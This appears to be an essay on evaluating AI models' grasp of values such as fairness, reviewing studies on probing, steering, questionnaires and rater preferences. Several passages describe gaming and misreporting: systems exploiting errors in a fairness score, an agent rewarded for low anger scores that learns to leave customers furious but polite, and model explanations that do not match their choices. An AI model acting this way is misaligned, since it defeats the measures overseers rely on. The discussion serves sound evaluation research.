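In an example with invented numbers, Alice visits a bakery in one town and eats fast food in two others. The bakery is on the street in the first town and behind an unlocked building in the other two. Assume that people who see two options pick their favourite 90% of the time, and that people who see one option take it. If Alice knows she can reach all three bakeries, the probability of her choices is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers fast food. A learner that assumes she knows this therefore gives the bakery only a 10% chance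 of being her favourite. A learner that allows for her not knowing also includes the cases where she sees no way into the bakery in the last two towns. The probability of her choices is then 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 if she prefers fast food. If all four combinations of preference and knowledge were equally likely beforehand, the bakery's chance rises to 83%.

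In simulated mazes, the joint model inferred the right preference in the difficult case, while the standard model gave high confidence to the wrong one. Rane and colleagues showed the same paths to 100 people. In the difficult case 70% identified the preference correctly, and in the three easier ones 98% or 99% did. People's judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and at 0.757 with the standard one, but these figures come from only four scenarios. The instructions also mentioned that walkers might overlook the openings, which gave participants the hypothesis they needed.

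The "concept" in these mazes is a single fact that the researchers knew to include, but real cases are less tidy. A manager who pays everyone the same bonus may think equal shares are fair, or she may believe in rewarding effort and not know who worked late. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can try to align values. That order may be too strict, since the joint model infers both at once. But a learner that is wrong about the manager's concepts will probably be wrong about her values too.

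### Checking a fairness feature

Suppose three people earn £900 together. One worked five hours and the others worked two hours each. Equal shares would be £300 each, and shares in proportion to hours would be £500, £200 and £200. People defend both divisions as fair. A test about cheating at cards can't show which concept of fairness a model has learned, because cheating is unfair under both.

In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory originally divided moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A revised version splits fairness into equality and proportionality. It groups equality with care, and proportionality with loyalty and authority, so the ordinary word "fairness" covers both sides of the theory's main division. A rival theory holds that moral judgements mostly reduce to perceived harm, so an evaluator also needs cases that are unfair but do little harm, such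 as a teacher giving her nephew a prize that no other pupil knew about.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for all five concerns in 14 models. They used a language model to expand a standard set of one-sentence scenarios to about 200 per concern, and experts reviewed the results. They derived a direction for each concern from differences in average activity, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did for emotions. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

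Those labels record which moral concern a post expresses. A student who complains that an honest exam was rigged expresses a concern about fairness. A high score for his post shows that the model detects talk about fairness, but doesn't show whether it can tell an honest exam from a rigged one. Yu and colleagues also kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label, which leaves out the posts most likely to show where people's concepts differ.

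The researchers used a good baseline of scenarios in the same format about breaches of convention that aren't moral wrongs. In all seven models without assistant training, every concern was distinguishable from this baseline, but only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B had the clearest separation, and its AUC averaged only 0.66 (0.5 is chance), even though the researchers chose the best layer for each concern.

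To check that the directions weren't just tracking negative language, they scored the scenarios with a word-based sentiment tool. On a scale from −1 (entirely negative) to +1 (entirely positive), the fairness scenarios averaged +0.04 and the conventional ones +0.01. This rules out a difference in vocabulary, but the fairness scenarios describe people doing wrong, so their neutral score suggests that the tool doesn't detect how bad the events are, while the model might.

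*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) came closer to isolating moral content. In a small open model, probes for six moral concerns had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for probes for six other properties, such as tense and topic. The model therefore seems to represent something that the moral sentences share. That shared feature may be emotion, because sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also upsetting. The paper leaves to future work a control that would use pairs of sentences that differ in emotional charge but not in morality. Without that control, a probe for "harm" could be detecting mostly distress.

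Yu and colleagues take their five separate directions as support for the view that morality has several parts and doesn't reduce to harm. But they calculated one direction for each label, and the same method would have given five separate directions for texts about cooking, tax, football, gardening and dentistry. Scenarios matched for perceived harm would be a better test, because if morality does reduce to harm, the differences between moral concerns should then shrink.

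Clustering can show how the concerns relate to one another, and here the evidence for the theory is poor. Reblitz-Richardson's probes did not divide into the theory's two groups at any layer. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, although the theory puts them in different groups. However, there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would have had a *p*-value of 0.10.

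Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, wouldn't help much either, because a bigot's standard of fairness can be as consistent as anyone's.

### Steering towards a value

Yu and colleagues also steered the models. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, adding the direction raised the corresponding score on a moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. For fairness, though, this score was the average of the equality and proportionality items. If steering raised equality by 0.6 points and lowered proportionality by 0.2, the fairness score would still rise by 0.2. The result shows that the direction affects answers about fairness, but it gives an evaluator little basis for predicting how the model would divide the £900.

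*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether successful steering is a sign of the right concept. It used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges human values in a circle. Compatible values such as benevolence and universalism are near each other, and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity are on opposite sides. With 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, the predicted similarity of any two is the cosine of the angle between them.

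On Qwen3.5-9B-Base, vectors from the best method matched the predicted similarities with a rank correlation of 0.51. The reported *p*-value, below 10<sup>−13</sup>, overstates the certainty because its calculation treats the 190 pairs of values as independent, although they come from only 20 vectors. Three other methods, which fit a vector to the desired output, steered the model about as well, but their correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12, too low to distinguish from zero. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, the best correlation fell to 0.33.

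A vector can therefore push a model towards a value without having that value's relations to other values. Abootorabi and colleagues found that when vectors fitted the circle better, steering towards one value also strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones, as strengthening a value does in people. An evaluator can test a fairness feature in the same way. Strengthening it should make the model give more weight to hours worked or equal shares, depending on which kind of fairness is being tested, and not just make it more generous to everybody.

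The scenarios should also surround the important fact with irrelevant detail. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports that language models generally outperformed non-experts on standard ethical vignettes, but argues that these vignettes come with the relevant facts already picked out. A page about the three workers' lunches and commutes, with their hours mentioned once, would test whether the model recognises what fairness depends on.

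Human moral judgements may not fit the theory used to evaluate a model. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) collected the morals that people and GPT-4o drew from stories, and used language models to mark which of ten Schwartz values each moral expressed. With GPT-4o as the annotator, 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of GPT-4o's were marked as expressing none of the values. With Gemini, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%. The rates depended heavily on the annotator, but with both, GPT-4o's morals fitted the theory better than people's did. A test based only on Schwartz's values could therefore reward a model for fitting the theory more closely than people do.

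### Questionnaires and conduct

Most research on models' values relies on asking the models about them. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A researcher could therefore report that a model had changed from one country's outlook to another's when only the format of the questions had changed.

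When the models were prompted to answer as people from each country would, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Optimising the prompt on half of the questions reduced this to 1.94. So another country's average answer was a better guide to Japanese opinion than the answer of a model prompted to respond as a Japanese person. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models portrayed different countries, their answers bunched near the middle of nearly every scale.

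In a case study, Khan and colleagues re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. They got a similar ranking of countries when the model had to state a preference, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among the 11 countries. The ranking therefore depends on how researchers ask. This doesn't prove that the model would treat everyone equally, because a system that has to decide whom to help first can't answer "neutral".

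A model can match a population's average answers and still misrepresent which answers people hold together, as Libovický (2026) points out in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*. Suppose half of a country wants higher taxes and the same half wants higher benefits. A model that says yes to each question half the time, independently, gets both averages right. But a quarter of its simulated citizens want higher benefits without higher taxes, a combination nobody in the country supports.

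Models' answers to questions about values also predict their behaviour poorly. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard tests of sexism, racism and morality. They compared the scores with how the models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised on moral dilemmas. None of the three tests predicted behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, so models with less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. Seventeen models are too few to give precise correlations, but scores on a useful test should at least correlate positively with behaviour.

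Yet the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this correlation reflects a shared method. A model that has learned to reject offensive statements will do so on every questionnaire, whatever it writes in a reference letter. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variation between 50 models on 45 questionnaires. Scores can also fail measurement invariance between people and models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a test in which models agreed with both a statement and its opposite, which biased scores by up to 1.5 scale points.

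Asking a model for its reasons isn't a reliable remedy. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that nearly all their explanations used the language of the most advanced stages in a theory of moral development, but that some models' explanations didn't match their choices. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for the right reasons).

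These findings also limit what we can conclude from Yu and colleagues' steering, because they measured success with a questionnaire. A fairness feature that changes a model's questionnaire answers may not change how the model allocates anything.

### What a rating records

Developers often train assistants on people's preferences. Raters compare two replies, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and training then favours replies with high predicted ratings. Khan and colleagues note that such training tends to optimise for annotators' approval, which does not always match what they value.

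Suppose a rater approves of advice to divide an inheritance equally between two sisters. Later she learns that one sister gave up her job for six years to care for their mother, and she changes her mind. Her rating accurately recorded what she approved of, given the facts she had. A system trained on that rating learns what looks fair to someone with only those facts, much as a model trained on observers' labels learns what looks angry to them.

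Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI could align with, including instructions, revealed preferences, the preferences people would have under ideal conditions, and values. Raters' choices are revealed preferences. An evaluator can test how far these differ from the raters' considered judgments by having them judge the same replies again a few days later, given the facts they lacked and the best argument against their first choice. If the trained system follows their first answers wherever they changed their minds, it has learned what gets raters' initial approval.

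But second thoughts aren't always better, because people can talk themselves into a convenient conclusion or be swayed by whichever argument they heard last. The evaluator should vary the order of the arguments and see which judgements stay the same.

### When a system optimises the score

An approximate concept may be good enough for sorting examples and still fail when a system searches for the example with the highest score. Suppose a feature scores plans for sharing out hospital appointments. For 199 plans in 200, its score equals the plan's true fairness, which is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The remaining plan hides its unfairness well, perhaps by discouraging poorer patients from joining the waiting list at all. Its true fairness is 1, but it scores 12. The system considers some number of random plans and chooses the one with the highest score:

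| Plans considered | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true fairness of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 10.7 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 1.1 |

The feature is very useful when the system chooses among ten plans, but with a thousand, the system almost always finds a plan that exploits the error, and the result is much worse than choosing at random. The score keeps rising as the number of plans grows, so somebody who watched only the score would think the system was improving. An ordinary test on 100 random plans would contain no misleading plan about 61% of the time.

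This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people or systems optimise for it. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) concludes that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. It also describes "siren worlds", which look good to the people evaluating them but aren't, so even a perfect model of human approval wouldn't solve the problem.

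"Almost never" depends on where the errors are and how widely the system searches. If the deceptive plans scored 8 instead of 12, a wide search would not select them. If the system chose at random from the top-scoring tenth of all plans, the average true fairness would be about 9.1, but one choice in twenty would be a deceptive plan. An evaluator should therefore inspect the plans the system selects when it searches as widely as it will in practice.

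The same thing can happen with an anger detector. If a company only uses it to monitor calls, the detector doesn't affect which calls it scores. But if the company rewards an automated agent for low anger scores, the agent may learn to handle calls in ways that leave customers furious but polite.

### How values differ from emotions

An evaluator has much less outside evidence for checking a judgement about fairness than for checking a label for anger. Brain scans may show that someone is making a moral judgement, but not whether the division they are judging is fair. Behaviour is also an uncertain guide, because people often act against values they sincerely hold. The evaluator must therefore rely mainly on what people endorse, and can improve that evidence by giving them more facts and more time.

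People can also be wrong about values and revise them. Someone testing a model in 1800 might have counted it as an error if the model classified slavery as unjust. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They also consider arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that undermine those values. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) warns that a system that imitates human behaviour will copy unethical behaviour, and proposes anchoring AI to concepts of intrinsic value instead. Whoever chooses those concepts could also be wrong.

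So a mismatch with human judgement isn't always the model's mistake. A doctor could correct Burge's patient on the use of "arthritis", but no profession has that authority over "fair". However, if an evaluator excused every mismatch as possible moral progress, no result could count against the model. A reasonable rule is to treat a mismatch as an error unless people who examine the case carefully come to agree with the model, and to record it as unresolved if they remain divided. The model shouldn't argue its own case to them, because a persuasive model could win their agreement even when it was wrong.

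*Position* (2026) draws a related distinction between reflecting people's values and applying moral principles correctly, and says that researchers have mostly tested whether models reflect people's values. Whether a model applies a principle correctly can be easier to check. If the principle is to pay people in proportion to their hours, £300 each is a wrong answer for the three workers, whatever people think of the principle.

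### When people disagree

A model could learn the whole spread of opinion instead of one answer, for example that 60% of a town considers a parking rule unfair. This is accurate and suits a system that only advises, but a system that acts has to turn the spread into a decision. If it follows the majority on a hundred rules and the same 40% disagree each time, that minority never gets its way. It could instead let each side prevail in proportion to its numbers, so that the minority gets its way on about 40 rules. Choosing between these procedures is itself a judgement about fairness.

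Another answer is to adopt the norms of one community, such as a hospital's staff and patients, so that the evaluator knows whom to ask. However, communities contain dissenters, their decisions affect outsiders, and their shared norms can be unjust. Models have also been poor at answering as members of a named group.

Gabriel proposes looking for principles that treat people fairly and command wide support, which changes the question from which values are right to how people with different values should choose rules. A developer might specify who takes part, what information they get and how they can change the rules later. The objection is that the designers need a concept of fairness before the procedure has produced one, and different sensible designs may lead to different results. Courts and constitutions are circular in the same way, but people still manage to use them, partly because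 they can agree on a procedure while disagreeing about outcomes. However, an evaluator who adopts this approach has no list of correct verdicts until the procedure has run, and has to test the model again whenever people revise the rules.
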